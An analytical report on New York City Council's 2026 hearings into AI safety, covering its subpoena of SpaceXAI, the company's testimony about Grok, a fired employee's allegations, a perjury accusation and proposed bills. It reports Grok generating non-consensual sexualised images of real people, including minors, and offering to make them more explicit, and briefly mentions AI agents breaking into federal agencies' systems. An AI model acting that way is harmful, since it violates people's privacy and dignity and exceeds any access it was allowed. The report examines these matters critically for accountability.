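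Of Kim's claims, this one bears most directly on the pictures that had angered the Council, but it has the least evidence. It rests on one translated phrase from a man who is suing the company. New Mexico's lawsuit, which includes a claim that staff warnings were ignored, may bring other employees' accounts into court. The rules that xAI gave its engineers and tutors for sexual images would be even better evidence, and the Council could subpoena them.

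## The subpoena and the missed hearing, September and October 2026

Between 15 and 17 September 2026, Menin wrote to the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXAI and asked them to take part in a hearing on AI safety, Stan reported. Only Meta accepted without pressure. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI agreed after Menin threatened them with subpoenas, and SpaceXAI agreed only after she threatened to go to court.

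### The letters to five companies

Menin sent her letters during a tense month for the AI industry. Jacob Coxon, an engineer at Anthropic, had just resigned and warned that AI could end in catastrophe. Within days, Anthropic's Dario Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Musk said they agreed that AI development needed to slow down, Izaguirre reported. *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight* (Chen, 2026) reports that AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, had also broken into computer systems, including those of several federal agencies. President Donald Trump nevertheless dismissed fears about AI as a "hoax". At the end of September he signed an agreement on voluntary steps that largely left the companies to police themselves.

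In their letter, Menin and the Council's general counsel, Ejebe, described a very broad investigation into risks to public safety, cybersecurity, economic stability, privacy, consumers and businesses. Sexualised images are not on that list, although privacy covers them well enough. A company that prepared from the list alone could reasonably have expected to talk mostly about hacking and loss of control.

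The Council also wanted the companies' views on legislation, and on 25 September it published a set of AI bills for discussion at the hearing. Menin said the Council was not "in any way looking to stifle innovation" (Gioino, 2026, *New York City writes bill to rein in AI*).

Replies were due the same Friday. Meta had agreed to send a member of its senior leadership, but Google and Anthropic had declined. Menin then authorised subpoenas for the four companies that had not accepted, and the Council planned to start serving them at 9 a.m. on Monday. On Sunday, OpenAI and Google agreed to appear. Anthropic confirmed late that night, a few hours before its subpoena was to be served.

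In the Council's announcement, Menin said that every company except Meta had confirmed that it would testify only after an explicit threat of subpoena, according to The Riverdale Press' *Major AI firms will testify in front of city council, Menin says* (2026). The threat alone was enough for three of the four companies. Their reluctance makes SpaceXAI look less unusual. Anthropic and Google had turned down the same invitation, and both presumably had lawyers who could have fought a subpoena, but the companies decided that a fight wasn't worth it.

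### The subpoena of 28 September

The Council said SpaceXAI had not answered Menin's letter. On Monday 28 September, Menin and Ejebe issued a subpoena to Musk and the company's AI unit, Menin's first as Speaker. She had intended to target what she called "bad actor corporations", according to Inside Political Law's *New York City Council Poised to Reinvigorate Investigative Authorities* (2026), which described subpoenas to private parties as a first for the Council. The subpoena to Musk's company tested a policy that Menin had announced before it was known that AI would be involved.

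The subpoena required Musk or another representative of the unit to testify on 5 October. Naming Musk guaranteed headlines, but the company could send a substitute who didn't know how Grok worked, such as a lobbyist. The Council could have asked for the person in charge of Grok's safety, or for someone able to speak about its image filters. But the looser wording meant the company couldn't excuse its absence by saying that a particular executive was busy.

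SpaceXAI had known about the request since mid-September, though a week is short notice for sworn testimony and a judge might have had some sympathy with a company that asked for more time. Anthropic accepted only eight days before the hearing and still sent a witness.

On the morning of the hearing, Chen reported that, according to a spokesperson for Menin, SpaceXAI had eventually responded to the subpoena but would probably not send anyone. Chen does not report what the response contained. If the company had objected that an AI model is outside the Council's jurisdiction, its absence would look like one side of a legal dispute. Menin's later accusation would be stronger if the company had declined without giving a reason, and weaker if it had asked for another date. The Council could clear this up by publishing the correspondence.

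### The hearing of 5 October

The Committee of the Whole met at City Hall at 11 a.m. for a session titled "Examining the Risks Posed by Artificial Intelligence", according to BetaNYC. CBS News' *New York City Council holds landmark AI oversight hearing* (2026) reported that the city called it the first hearing of its kind in the country and the world. If that means questioning AI companies under oath, the claim is overstated, since Altman had testified to a US Senate subcommittee in May 2023. Stan relayed the Council's narrower claim that this would be the first public sworn testimony by major AI companies since the recent reports of incidents involving their models.

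Four companies sent witnesses:

- Logan Graham, head of Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which probes the company's models for dangerous abilities
- Morgan Dwyer, head of policy development and operations at OpenAI
- Shane Cahill, director of AI policy and legislation at Meta
- Alice Friend, a global director of AI policy at Google

None of the four witnesses ran a company, although Gioino reported that the Council had called Altman and other AI heads to testify. Only Graham's job was mainly about testing models, while the other three worked on policy. SpaceXAI therefore followed its competitors' practice when it later chose a government affairs manager as its witness. A policy specialist can be a good witness if engineers have briefed them properly, so the job title alone is weak evidence of whether a company took the hearing seriously.

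The exchange that drew most attention began when Menin asked each company's representative to quantify the risk from AI in the worst catastrophic scenario. Dwyer answered, "I don't know", and added that it did not matter whether the chance of catastrophe was 1, 10 or 20 per cent, because none of those levels was "remotely acceptable". Menin called this "flippant at best". Izaguirre reported that Dwyer stood by the answer and said the commitment to safety was what mattered.

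Cahill said he did not have a precise quantifiable framework in front of him, according to BKReader's *AI Could ‘End in Human Extinction’*. Menin replied that it was "troubling at best" that the companies could not quantify such serious risks. Izaguirre quotes no figure from Graham or Friend either. Graham told the Council that Anthropic welcomed "smart regulation" and that state and local governments had a part in developing it. He also said companies had to "work relentlessly to do the science of mitigating the risks".

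Menin asked for a probability that nobody can give with much confidence. AI has never caused a catastrophe of the kind she meant, so there is no record from which to calculate a rate, and experts' estimates vary enormously. A witness who said "3 per cent" under oath would have sounded more forthcoming but told the Council little more. Dwyer was also right that a company doesn't need to know whether the risk is 10 or 20 per cent to see that either is too high.

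But Dwyer's answer doesn't settle the question. Dwyer then said that developers should not train models unless they can make an "extremely strong case" that people can keep them under control. Someone has to decide when a case is strong enough, which requires judging how much risk remains. A company that cannot give even a rough range for that risk, or explain what would change its mind, is asking legislators to trust its judgement. Menin would probably have learned more by asking which test results would make OpenAI stop training a model, who inside the company could order the stop, and whether anyone outside would know.

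Dwyer's standard is demanding, though. It applies before a company trains a model, so it would stop a dangerous one earlier than a rule about release would. But it describes what developers "should" do, and OpenAI would still judge whether it had complied. The Council was considering a bill to require third-party approval of AI systems, which would take part of that judgement away from the developer. Izaguirre reported that the company witnesses said they were open to some of the Council's suggestions. Anthropic welcomed regulation, which is a little awkward given that it had refused the invitation ten days earlier.

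The companies' former employees were blunter. Coxon told the Council that humanity was more likely than not to lose control of AI on the current path, and that this could end in human extinction. Coxon said the companies moved fast and fixed things later, like startups, and that this approach suited a photo-sharing app but not AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, rejected the argument that American companies must press on because China will, saying that China might endanger people's lives later but this was no reason to let American companies do so now. The Council had also invited Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, and officials responsible for the city's technology, cybersecurity, consumer protection and emergency planning.

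This gives some idea of the questioning SpaceXAI would have faced. Menin wanted direct answers, preferably with figures, and was impatient with general assurances. She criticized OpenAI and Meta harshly even though both attended, so SpaceXAI's absence doesn't fully explain her later criticism of it. But she also called a defensible answer flippant, which suggests she was hard to satisfy, and her verdict on a witness can't settle how good the testimony was.

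SpaceXAI's absence mattered most when the discussion moved from extinction to fake images. BKReader reported that the bills before the Council included measures against deceptive deepfakes, and that Asato described at the same session what Grok had done with pictures of her. The other companies could discuss filters and consent in general terms, but only SpaceXAI could explain why Grok had accepted requests for such images, what the company had changed since January, and why some images had stayed online.

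### The threat of court action

After the missed hearing, Menin accused the company of directly violating the subpoena and said the Council intended to go to court over it, according to Bot Mutiny, which relays CNBC's reporting. The Council had warned on 28 September that it could ask the New York State Supreme Court to enforce the subpoena.

Her accusation is accurate if the subpoena's terms were as reported. The Council had required Musk or a representative to testify on 5 October, and nobody came. Replying in writing did not satisfy a demand for live testimony. No judge decided whether the subpoena was valid. If SpaceXAI doubted the Council's authority, it could have gone to court before 5 October instead of leaving the Council to start the case.

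The coverage by Chen, Izaguirre and BKReader includes no public explanation from SpaceXAI, and the company did not respond to CNBC's request for comment. It may have doubted the Council's jurisdiction, or wanted to avoid sworn testimony while Kim, Asato and others were suing it. The second motive would be understandable, since lawyers in those cases could use anything its witness said. But the other four companies also had reasons to be careful. OpenAI and Anthropic testified under oath only weeks after reports of their models' misbehaviour.

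### The agreement to appear

On Tuesday 13 October, eight days after the missed hearing, the Council announced that SpaceXAI would testify before the Committee on Technology on Friday 16 October at 10 a.m. In the announcement, Menin repeated that the company's earlier absence was "unacceptable" and said it had agreed to testify after the Council said it intended to have a judge enforce the subpoena. BKReader reported her remarks on the hearing itself, in which she again credited the subpoena and the threat of further legal action. CBS News' *Elon Musk's SpaceX testifies at NYC Council meeting on AI safety* (2026) gives the same order of events.

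Menin's explanation is plausible, although she had an interest in showing that her first subpoena had worked. The initial penalties were too small to worry SpaceXAI, so publicity probably mattered more. During a court case, people would have kept hearing that four competitors had answered questions while Musk's company had not, and that Musk had recently joined the calls for a slowdown. The company could avoid that publicity by sending one manager to City Hall, and it would have had to testify anyway if it had lost in court.

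The agreement also suited the Council, because a judge might have taken months to rule or ruled against the Council. Instead, Menin got a sworn witness 18 days after issuing the subpoena.

The delay both helped and hurt SpaceXAI. The company no longer had to face all 51 members together, and its staff could watch more than ten hours of questioning before preparing their own witness. But on 5 October it would have been one of five companies in a discussion largely about hypothetical catastrophes, while on 16 October it appeared without competitors and the Council could spend the session on Grok. After Asato's testimony, SpaceXAI could hardly claim that it hadn't expected questions about sexualised images.

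## What SpaceXAI told the Council on 16 October

Gabriela Castillo Madrid, SpaceXAI's senior manager of global government affairs, testified under oath by video link. EFE's report, carried by Calibre800, mentions company executives but names only her. BKReader names no other company witness. *New York City Council to question SpaceX official over AI safety* (Norman-Diamond and Cirrone, 2026), published on the morning of the hearing, also listed only her. None of the three reports mentions written testimony from the company.

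The account below relies on press reports and the Council's news release, which quote very few of her words. The Council was questioning her, so its release probably favours the moments that went badly for her. She may have given fuller answers that nobody reported.

### The company's focus on safety

Castillo Madrid apparently told the committee that SpaceXAI was focused on safety. Calibre800 reported that Menin described the company's testimony that way in her closing remarks. The coverage does not quote Castillo Madrid's own words on this or include any supporting details she gave.

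Details matter because every AI company describes itself as focused on safety. SpaceXAI could have answered Kim's figure of three safety-training staff with the current number, or explained what its staff test before releasing a new version of Grok, but the coverage doesn't show that it did either.

### Menin's picture of herself

Menin told Castillo Madrid that she had got a sexualised picture of herself from Grok within seconds, and asked how that could happen under its "strict controls". Castillo Madrid replied that her safety team "could look into that specific instance". The Riverdale Press' *‘Unable to produce answers to basic questions,’* (2026) quotes the exchange from the Council's release. According to EFE, Grok had also offered Menin options for making the picture more sexual.

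BKReader reports that Menin demonstrated this during the hearing. According to the release, she described something she had already done, which seems more likely. The phrase "strict controls" may have come from the witness's testimony, a company document, or Menin herself, so it is poor evidence of what SpaceXAI claimed.

The offer to investigate was a reasonable first response. To explain one picture, an engineer would need to know what Menin typed, whether she uploaded a photograph, which account she used, and whether she was in the Grok app or on X. The coverage includes none of these details, and a manager could hardly have worked them out during a video call.

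But Castillo Madrid didn't need an investigation to say whether Grok was supposed to make such a picture. BKReader reported that she did not directly address the images. There were at least three possible answers, and they have very different implications:

- The company's rules forbade the picture and a filter missed it. That would be a technical failure, and the Council could have asked how often it happens.
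- The rules allowed it, because the picture was suggestive but not explicit. Then the filters had worked as intended, and the Council's quarrel was with the rules.
- The January restriction did not apply, because it covered only the Grok account on X and Menin had used the app.

Menin's test is limited evidence because she consented to the picture and a single success does not show how often Grok refuses. It does show that the request took little effort. A stranger with her photograph could presumably have done the same, unless Grok could tell that the user was Menin.

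The offer of something more sexual is harder to explain as a mistake. A filter can miss a bad request by accident, and a determined user can sometimes trick one. But if EFE's account is right, Grok suggested going further, and a user who accepted would not have been bypassing any safeguard. EFE does not say whether the options were buttons in the app or suggestions that the model wrote. If they were buttons, somebody at the company designed them, and if the model wrote them, its training or instructions had failed to prevent it. Either way, other users would probably have received similar offers, so it was too narrow to investigate only "that specific instance".

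SpaceXAI did state a position five weeks later, when Oregon and Virginia sued. Its spokesperson told Silverman that explicit images of real people made without their consent had no place on X or in Grok. Castillo Madrid could have begun with that statement on 16 October. It would have led to an awkward question about whether Menin's picture counted as explicit, but the Council would have known which rule it was discussing.

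### Minors

EFE reported that Menin was visibly upset about the thousands of sexualised images of women and minors circulating online without consent. The coverage does not record a separate question to Castillo Madrid about children, or anything she said about them. In the November statement, the company called protecting children "non-negotiable" and said that sexual content involving minors, whether real or AI-generated, had no place in Grok. That statement was a response to a lawsuit, not sworn testimony, so it can't show what she told the Council about children.

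The Council would have learned most from asking how many requests for sexual images of children Grok had refused since January, how many such images had got past its safeguards, and how quickly staff had removed them. A government affairs manager could have brought those figures if the company had been willing to share them.

### Kim's dismissal

Asked about Devin Kim, Castillo Madrid testified that she was unaware of his dismissal and of the allegations he had raised, BKReader reported. Kang, citing the broadcaster PIX11, also reported that she said she did not know about it. EFE instead reported Menin's complaint that the witness had avoided commenting on the dismissal.

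The difference matters for a sworn witness because "I don't know" is a factual claim that can be false, while declining to comment makes no claim. She probably did deny knowledge, since two accounts report it, and Menin seems to have seen the denial as a way of avoiding the subject.

Kim had sued the company four months earlier, and Reuters and The Guardian had covered the case. Castillo Madrid's job is dealing with governments, so she may never have handled the dispute. It is odder that nobody told her about it before a hearing on Grok's safety. One possible reason is that lawyers defending a lawsuit prefer witnesses who cannot help the other side, but there is no direct evidence of that here.

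Her answer left open whether anyone had looked into the report on bias that Kim says he sent to the legal department, and whether the company had rebuilt its safety team after he left. A more usual reply, that the company disputes Kim's claims and won't discuss a pending case, would also have frustrated the Council, but it would at least have established that SpaceXAI contested his account.

### Privacy, whistleblowers and loss of control

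After the hearing, De La Rosa, the committee's chair, said AI companies had been "unable to produce answers to basic questions" about privacy, guardrails, whistleblower protections and the risks of rogue AI, meaning systems that act outside human control. The Riverdale Press put the remark in a headline about SpaceXAI's testimony, but she was speaking of more than one company, and four others had testified on 5 October. The remark suggests that these subjects also came up with Castillo Madrid, but it does not show what members asked her or how she replied.

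Castillo Madrid could have given basic answers on two of the subjects from existing documents and law. The June framework covers loss of control. On whistleblowers, California's frontier AI law requires large developers to give staff an anonymous way to report serious dangers, and she could have explained how SpaceXAI's channel works and whether anyone had used it. If she could not, she was badly prepared, though that alone would not show that the company lacked a channel.

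Privacy is a broader subject. Members might have wanted to know whether SpaceXAI trains Grok on posts from X, how long it keeps uploaded photographs, or what a person can do when someone else uploads a picture of them. The last question applied to Jess Asato's case and is the most closely tied to Grok's record.

### Holding back a model that fails its tests

EFE reported that on 5 October Menin pressed the companies, under oath, to commit to withholding any model that failed an internal or external safety evaluation. SpaceXAI was absent that day, and coverage of the 16 October testimony does not mention her making the same demand of Castillo Madrid.

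The written framework answers only part of the question. It lets the company decide which risks are acceptable, so a bad internal result would stop a release only if managers thought it was bad enough. An external evaluation is a harder test of the company's intentions because people outside the company decide whether a model has failed. Castillo Madrid could have said yes or no when asked whether SpaceXAI would hold back a version of Grok if an outside evaluator decided it had failed.

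## Why the Council found the testimony not credible

Menin gave her verdict as she finished with the witness on 16 October, and the Council sent out a news release the same day. The strongest wording comes from EFE's Spanish report, carried by Calibre800:

| EFE's Spanish | English translation | What Menin was describing |
|---|---|---|
| «total y completamente insatisfactorias» | totally and completely unsatisfactory | SpaceX's explanations of its AI safety protocols |
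| «inaceptables» | unacceptable | the same explanations |
| «poco creíbles» | not very credible | the same explanations |
| «no es creíble y es inaceptable» | is not credible and is unacceptable | the testimony, in her closing remarks |

Menin presumably said all this in English, so the translations in the table may not match her words. "Poco creíbles" is a little milder than "no es creíble", but both could come from the same English phrase.

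The release was more restrained. In the passages that The Riverdale Press and BKReader quote, Menin called the testimony "simply unacceptable". She said it raised further questions and showed that governments worldwide need to put AI safeguards in place. She did not accuse the witness in those passages of saying anything untrue.

Menin's descriptions of the testimony as unsatisfactory, unacceptable and not credible are three different criticisms. An answer can be unsatisfactory because it is too short, and unacceptable because the listener is appalled by what the company did. To call it not credible, Menin needed some reason to think it was false or that the witness was in no position to know. The hearing gave her plenty of support for the first two criticisms and much less for the third.

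### Who spoke for the Council

The coverage does not report that the Council or the Committee on Technology held a vote, passed a resolution or issued a written finding on the testimony. The rejection consists of statements by Menin and De La Rosa. As Speaker, Menin could not have voted on a committee finding.

EFE's text attributes the verdict to Menin, but the headline in the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color, *Nueva York considera "inaceptables" las explicaciones de SpaceX* (2026), attributes it to New York. A day later the newspaper ran a revised version with a headline that attributes it to the Council, *Concejo de Nueva York califica de “poco creíbles” las respuestas de SpaceX* (2026).

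De La Rosa had more standing to speak for the committee, since she chairs it. She complained that AI companies had not answered basic questions, which is different from saying their answers were false. BKReader also quotes Deputy Speaker Nantasha Williams, but she discussed the danger of fake images of public officials and did not assess the witness. So the charge that the testimony lacked credibility is Menin's, and other members may or may not share it.

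### Menin's picture and the "strict controls"

According to EFE, Menin argued that the facts contradicted the company's claim to focus on safety. Her main evidence was a sexualised picture of herself that she had got from Grok within seconds.

How much one picture proves depends on what the company claimed. A single example would refute a claim that Grok never makes such pictures, but if the company said only that the controls were strict, it could reply that strict controls sometimes fail.

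The number of attempts matters too. If Grok blocked 99 out of every 100 requests like Menin's, the chance of getting at least one picture would rise from 1 per cent with one attempt to 50 per cent with 69. The coverage doesn't give the number of times Menin tried, though "within seconds" suggests once or twice.

If her first attempt worked, that is fairly strong evidence against a filter that blocks nearly everything. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, one success in one attempt rules out a blocking rate above 95 per cent, but it is compatible with a filter that stops nine requests in ten, or with no filter at all. Failed attempts are also less likely to become public, because a Council member whose attempt failed would have had nothing dramatic to show.

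With a measured failure rate, the Council could judge how big the problem is. If users made a million such requests, a filter that failed 1 per cent of the time would let through 10,000 pictures. The Council could also see whether Grok had improved since January and how it compared with its competitors.

Measuring it would not be very hard. Testers could use photographs of volunteers, write a few hundred differently worded requests, run each one several times in the Grok app and on X, and count how many produced a picture the rules forbid. They would also need to include harmless requests, since a filter that refused everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

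The Center for Countering Digital Hate's estimate of 3 million sexualised images does not give this rate, because the Center sampled pictures that Grok had already made, and a blocked request produces no picture. The Center's definition of a sexualised image was also broad. According to a news article in the record of the U.S. House of Representatives (2026), it covered any picture that showed someone in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual. That would include some ordinary beach photographs. The definition suits a study of undressing requests, but a company with looser rules would count fewer of the same pictures as sexual.

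SpaceXAI is best placed to work out the rate because it should have records of the requests it blocked. Outsiders can run their own tests, but they might be sued. According to the same article, Musk sued the Center in 2023 over its collection of data from X. A court dismissed the case, and an appeal was pending in early 2026.

Menin could have found stronger evidence in the filing SpaceX made before its stock market flotation. According to OECD's *SpaceX Faces Legal and Reputational Fallout Over Grok AI's Explicit Content* (2026), a machine-written summary, SpaceX disclosed in the filing that Grok's "Spicy" and "Unhinged" modes had reduced safety filters and that Grok had generated non-consensual explicit images, some involving minors.

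The filing does not prove that the testimony was false, because a company can offer adults a looser mode and still strictly forbid pictures of real people. But asking Castillo Madrid to reconcile the filing with "strict controls" would have tested the claim better than Menin's picture did, since the filing describes design decisions and a record of harm, while the picture could have been a fluke. The coverage does not mention anyone asking this.

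### Kim's account and the focus on safety

Menin also said Devin Kim's testimony contradicted the company's claim to focus on safety. Kim had told the committee that three of 200 technical employees worked on safety training, and that the company found "tasteful nudes" acceptable.

Even if everything Kim said is true, it would show that xAI gave safety a low priority while he worked there, until September 2025. The company's priorities could have changed by the time Castillo Madrid spoke thirteen months later, after an international scandal, a change of ownership and at least two revisions of the safety framework. Kim's evidence therefore does not strictly contradict a claim about October 2026.

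Some evidence suggests that the neglect continued after he left. An article republished by Encode, an advocacy group, describes a letter citing Washington Post reporting that xAI had just "two or three" people working on safety as of January, apparently January 2026. That is close to Kim's figure, and it dates from the month when the company was under the most pressure over pictures of people digitally undressed.

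The two figures may not be independent, because Kim or one of his former colleagues could have been the newspaper's source. They may also count different things, since "working on safety" could cover more than safety training. Still, the later figure makes it harder to dismiss Kim's account as true only when the company was small and new.

SpaceXAI had about nine months before the hearing in which it could have hired a proper safety team. As far as the coverage shows, its witness, Castillo Madrid, gave no newer staffing figure, and Menin could reasonably count that silence against the company. The silence doesn't prove that SpaceXAI failed to hire a team, because Castillo Madrid may not have known the number, but the company knew it and had chosen her to speak.

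Directly after Kim's claim about nudes, EFE reports Menin's distress at the images circulating online and quotes her harshest words, "really shocking, offensive and totally unacceptable". She seems to have used those words to condemn the company's conduct rather than to question its witness's truthfulness.

On the whole, this ground is strong enough to justify doubting the company but too weak to justify calling its witness untruthful. "Focused on safety" is so vague that hardly any evidence could show it to be false, since SpaceXAI could say it with three people working on safety or three hundred.

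### The questions without answers

EFE reports that Menin found it "extremely worrying" that the witness had avoided commenting on Kim's dismissal. The subject was relevant because a company's safeguards depend partly on how it treats its critics. Engineers who fear being fired for raising a problem may keep quiet, and managers may then hear about a weak filter only after people outside the company have used it.

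Castillo Madrid said nothing false by not answering, but the exchange damaged her authority. If she really knew nothing of the dismissal or of Kim's allegations, she was badly placed to vouch for safety work inside the company, because she had not heard of its most prominent internal critic. On this view, Menin was right to give her general assurances little weight, even if she was being honest.

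De La Rosa complained more broadly that the companies could not answer basic questions about privacy, guardrails, whistleblower protections and rogue AI. Her complaint is hard to verify because it is unclear which company failed to answer on which subject. The reported exchange about Menin's picture supports her complaint at least on guardrails.

De La Rosa concluded from this that the companies "cannot self-regulate". That does not quite follow, because how well a witness testifies may not reflect how well the company's engineers work. A simpler argument for outside regulation is that nobody outside SpaceXAI can check whether its safeguards work, and the company can change its rules whenever it likes. Both would be true even if Castillo Madrid had answered every question well.

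Menin had already concluded before she heard the testimony that self-regulation by the industry was not enough. *馬斯克 SpaceXAI 遭紐約傳喚作證 市議會聚焦 AI 倫理與潛在風險* (葉, 2026), a Chinese-language report published two days before the hearing, relayed this view. After the hearing, Menin said, "Self-regulation is not enough." She may well be right, but it would be wrong to say the Council learned this from SpaceXAI's witness.

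### The accusation of lying under oath

Menin went further when she spoke to reporters afterwards. Castillo Madrid had said she did not know about Kim's dismissal, and Kang quotes Menin as saying of her, "I believe she is lying even under oath". Kang comments that the remark raised the possibility of perjury.

Kang's article also exists in Korean, and the English reads like a translation, so Menin's exact words may have been different. The accusation is the most serious criticism anyone made of the testimony, but it is also the most thinly sourced. Neither EFE's report nor the quoted parts of the Council's release include it.

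Under article 210 of New York's Penal Law, intentionally false testimony is third-degree perjury, a misdemeanour, even on a trivial point. If the false testimony is material, meaning it matters to the proceeding, it is first-degree perjury, a felony with a maximum sentence of seven years.

To convict Castillo Madrid of the felony, a prosecutor would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that:

- she did know about the dismissal or the allegations when she denied it
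- she gave the false answer intentionally, rather than through confusion or a lapse of memory
- the answer was material to an inquiry into AI safety

Materiality would probably be the easiest of these. A false statement can be material if it affects how much the listener should believe the witness on the main subject, and her ignorance of Kim did affect that. Her lawyers could reply that the Council was investigating Grok's safeguards, not what one manager had read about an employment dispute.

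Proving what she knew would be much harder. The press coverage of Kim's lawsuit shows that she could easily have known about it, but not that she did. A prosecutor would need something like an email to her about the case, a briefing note that named Kim, or a colleague who remembered discussing it with her. The colleague alone would not be enough, because under New York law a single witness's uncorroborated testimony cannot establish that a statement is false.

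Her answer, which Kang quotes as "I do not know about that incident", is also ambiguous. She might have meant that she had never heard of the dismissal, or that she had heard of it but didn't know what had happened. BKReader reports that she was unaware of both the dismissal and the allegations, which fits the first meaning better. The exact question and answer would show which she meant.

In *Bronston v. United States* (1973), the Supreme Court held that a misleading but literally true answer is not perjury under the federal statute, and that the questioner is responsible for getting a precise answer. New York has its own statute, but the same practical lesson applies. Menin could have asked the witness whether anyone at SpaceXAI had ever mentioned Kim's lawsuit to her, and whether she had read about it while preparing.

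The order of the witnesses might matter too, but the coverage does not give it. If Castillo Madrid watched Kim testify before her own turn, she could not truthfully have said that she was still unaware of his allegations, although she might have meant that she hadn't known of them before that day.

The Council cannot prosecute anyone, so it would have to refer the matter to a district attorney, who would decide whether to investigate. Kang, BKReader and The Riverdale Press report no such referral. De La Rosa announced plans for letters, legislation and advocacy. If the committee believed that the witness had lied, it could start by asking SpaceXAI in writing when she first learned of the case and demanding her briefing papers.

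Without evidence of that kind, Menin's accusation is an understandable suspicion, but large companies do send badly briefed people to hearings. She should not have publicly called a named employee a liar on this evidence.

### The case for the witness

Castillo Madrid's job is to explain the company to officials, so there is no reason to expect her to know how an image classifier works or why one request got through. An engineer might have answered Menin quickly. SpaceXAI has less of an excuse than she does, because it chose her to testify.

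Litigation gave the company a better reason to be cautious. By October it faced Kim's suit, Asato's claim and several others over Grok's images, and the OECD's summary reports that SpaceX had reserved more than $500 million for potential litigation losses. Under the federal rules of evidence, a party can use a statement by an opponent's employee against that opponent if the statement concerns the employee's job. State rules vary, but a sensible defence lawyer would have told Castillo Madrid to say as little as possible, because a careless remark about Kim or the filters could have hurt the company far more in court than a bad hearing would.

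This explains why her answers were thin, and it weakens the inference that the company had no better ones. But the Council still had to judge the safeguards without the information.

Menin had political reasons to be severe. 葉 reported that the Council was considering up to ten bills on AI, and a company that seems evasive strengthens the case for passing them. She also had a promise of subpoenas to keep. In August her spokesperson, Henry Robins, told City & State (2026) that the Council would consider "all appropriate tools" to hold private companies and the city government to account.

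It would be too cynical to explain the verdict by politics alone. Menin could have claimed success even with an excellent witness, because the subpoena would then have produced real answers. Her picture of herself was also a fair challenge to the company, whatever she hoped to gain from it. The bills are a reason to check her claims against other evidence. The Reuters tests and the company's own filing support her complaint about Grok, but not her accusation against Castillo Madrid.

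The reports by EFE, BKReader, Kang and The Riverdale Press contain no reply from SpaceXAI or Musk to Menin's verdict or to the accusation of lying. The company later defended itself over Asato's case on 29 October and responded to the lawsuits by Oregon and Virginia on 23 November. As reported, neither statement dealt with Menin's picture or with what the witness knew about Kim.

Those four reports also quote no independent lawyer or AI researcher on whether the hearing was fair or the testimony adequate. 葉 wrote that the companies that had appeared on 5 October had offered no clear solutions to the risks of AI, but that was before SpaceXAI testified.

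## What the Council proposed next and what a city can do

The Riverdale Press reported that De La Rosa said after the hearing that the Committee on Technology had letters "prepared for follow-up" and would pursue more legislation and advocacy. The coverage does not show whether the committee sent the letters, what questions they contained or whether SpaceXAI replied. The Council no longer needed a judge to make the company attend, because it had already appeared.

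BKReader linked two bills to the hearing: Intro. 504, on AI depictions of elected officials, and a bill from Menin to reward whistleblowers. intro.nyc's *Recent Legislation Changes* (2026), a log of the Council's actions on bills, shows no action on either between 30 October and 24 November. On 24 November, the Council's calendar on intro.nyc listed no session of the Committee on Technology through 17 December. Its only item on AI was a hearing about healthcare on 11 December, before other committees.

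Two months without a vote is not unusual. The full Council passed Intro. 891, Menin's ban on using personal data to set individualised prices, on 12 November, and judging by the bill's number, she had probably introduced it around May. Its passage also shows the Council is willing to regulate how private companies use algorithms.

### Intro. 504 and pictures of officials

Deputy Speaker Nantasha Williams introduced Intro. 504 on 29 January 2026, the same month users were asking Grok to undress people on X. Under the bill, as summarised in intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 504* (2026), an elected official or candidate could write to the owner of a generative AI system to refuse permission for manipulated audio, photos or videos with their likeness. The owner would then have to stop users from generating such material. Each depiction users still generated could cost the owner up to $2,500,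 and the official could also ask a court to forbid the use of their image. The bill exempts material that a third party processes outside the owner's control.

The bill had 15 sponsors, according to intro.nyc's *Nantasha M. Williams*. At the end of November it was still before the Committee of the Whole, which had put off a decision.

Intro. 504 would protect council members better than most of the people whose pictures prompted their questions. It would have covered Menin's picture of herself if she had first sent SpaceXAI a notice. It would not help Ashley St. Clair, or a student whose classmate uploads her photograph, because neither holds or seeks office. Jess Asato holds office in Britain, but the summary does not specify whether foreign politicians count.

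Extending the notices to everyone would be difficult. A filter can easily block a politician's name, but a user can upload a photograph without typing a name. Grok would have to compare each face with reference pictures of everyone who had sent a notice. That may be workable for a few hundred politicians, but covering millions of New Yorkers would require a huge database of faces, which would create another privacy problem. A ban on a type of edit avoids this because it can be enforced without identifying the person in the picture.

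### A share of the penalties for whistleblowers

Menin's other bill would give whistleblowers who report violations by AI companies a share of the fines or penalties recovered. WNYC's *The NYC Council is tackling AI* describes the programme as a pilot and the first of its kind in the country.

BKReader calls the bill Introduction 2605, but that is unlikely to be its permanent number, because the Council's permanent numbers had reached only 1202 by 24 November. It would fit a temporary number from October, since a bill on algorithms in schools had the temporary number T2026-2129 in June, according to *Annual reporting on algorithmic tools approved for use in schools* (2026).

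Neither BKReader nor *NYC Lawmakers Propose Financial Rewards for AI Whistleblowers* (Cattan, 2026) gives the percentage that a whistleblower would receive. As a rough guide, the federal Securities and Exchange Commission's programme pays 10 to 30 per cent. If Intro. 504 were law, the reward applied to it, and an engineer proved that Grok had made 1,000 forbidden depictions, the maximum fine would be $2.5 million. At those rates, the engineer would receive between $250,000 and $750,000 from a fine of that size.

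That may not be enough for a senior employee. Daniel Kokotajlo, who testified on 5 October, risked nearly $2 million in equity in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise OpenAI, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). For an employee's share to offset a loss of that size, the city would have to collect about $6.7 million if the share were 30 per cent, or $20 million if it were 10 per cent.

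The bill addresses a real problem at the hearing, where Castillo Madrid told the Council very little. People inside the company know things that outsiders can't find out, such as how many requests the filters miss. But a reward depends on a violation, so the Council would have to pass rules for AI companies before it could pay anyone for reporting a breach. Sayidali and colleagues recall that 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in 2024 that ordinary whistleblower law did not help them, because the risks they feared were not yet illegal. Devin Kim might have had the same difficulty with his warnings about weapons.

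A reward also arrives late, if at all, and does not stop a manager from firing the engineer in the meantime. In August 2026, federal protection for AI whistleblowers was still a proposal. But state officials in Albany were at least asking whistleblowers to contact them, as Clark (2026) reported in September in *New York wants AI whistleblowers to reach out*.

### The Office of Algorithmic Accountability

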